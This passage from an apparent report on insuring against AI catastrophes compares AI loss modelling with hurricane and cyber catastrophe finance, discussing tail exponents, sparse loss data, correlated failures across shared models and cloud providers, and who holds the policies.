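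Lloyd's gives the mildest version of its payments attack a 3.32% chance of happening within five years and the worst version a 0.12% chance. It also calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would fit a 3.32% chance in a single year, so the intended frequency is uncertain by a factor of about five. On either reading, the probability falls fast enough from the mildest version to the worst to imply an exponent of roughly 1.8. That is much more encouraging than the 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues fitted to claims, but it is based on probabilities that Lloyd's assigned to three scenarios.

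The largest estimates also include lost output, much of which nobody has to compensate. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and property damage made up only $56 billion. If an AI catastrophe followed the same pattern, a tower that paid only for direct damage would leave most of the economic loss uncovered, even if it never ran out of money.

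### How far the comparison with hurricanes holds

Disaster finance and AI finance use the same arithmetic, and both deal with heavy-tailed losses. Chen and Wang cite tail exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes and about 0.7 for some windstorms, which overlap with the estimates for cyberattacks.

The biggest difference from a hurricane is that an AI failure usually has a developer or deployer whom victims can sue. But that company may have limited its liability by contract, as in the faulty update. And if a criminal causes the damage with a model whose weights anyone can download, the victims may find nobody worth suing.

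The comparison is weakest on loss data. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) uses a simulated catalogue of 100,000 years of natural disasters, built using physical science and past records. Henderson and colleagues could draw on a list of only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, and 82% of the losses came from 1998 to 2004. Even recent events are hard to measure. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage appears on that list at $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's estimate for large American companies alone.

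AI losses can be even harder to count because many appear as ordinary claims. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure for this reason. Old data may also mislead, because AI risk changes much faster than hurricane risk does. CSIS cites an estimate that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

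Hurricane Melissa cost Jamaica more than half of a year's GDP but left most of the insurers and lenders who helped it unharmed. Bolivar explains in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a model failure can hit many industries and countries at once. There may then be fewer unharmed places to send help. But a given loss is easier to bear when it is spread widely. The update's $50 billion loss is less than 0.2% of America's yearly output, and most of the 10,000 firms might survive it without help.

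Insurers of natural disasters also benefit from losses that are mostly independent, since an earthquake in Japan does not cause a hurricane in Florida. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* puts the 1-in-250-year global insured loss at $606 billion, only about 3.5 times the annual average. AI failures are less likely to be independent because so many businesses use the same models.

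Some practices reduce that dependence. Trout and colleagues report that most companies building AI applications keep a backup from another model provider, and that developers fix flaws quickly. People can also limit a disaster already under way, as companies did in the NotPetya attack by switching off computers the malware had not yet reached. But three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on, so a firm's main model and its backup could fail together. Losses are therefore probably more correlated for AI than for hurricanes, though nobody knows by how much.

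Finally, the policyholder differs. Jamaica's government bought the hurricane cover, received the money within weeks, and could spend it on people who had no insurance and no legal claim. Under most proposals for AI catastrophes, the developer or a mutual of developers would hold the policy, and the insurer would pay once the developer was liable. Victims could receive far more money than Jamaican households did, but they might have to spend years in court first.
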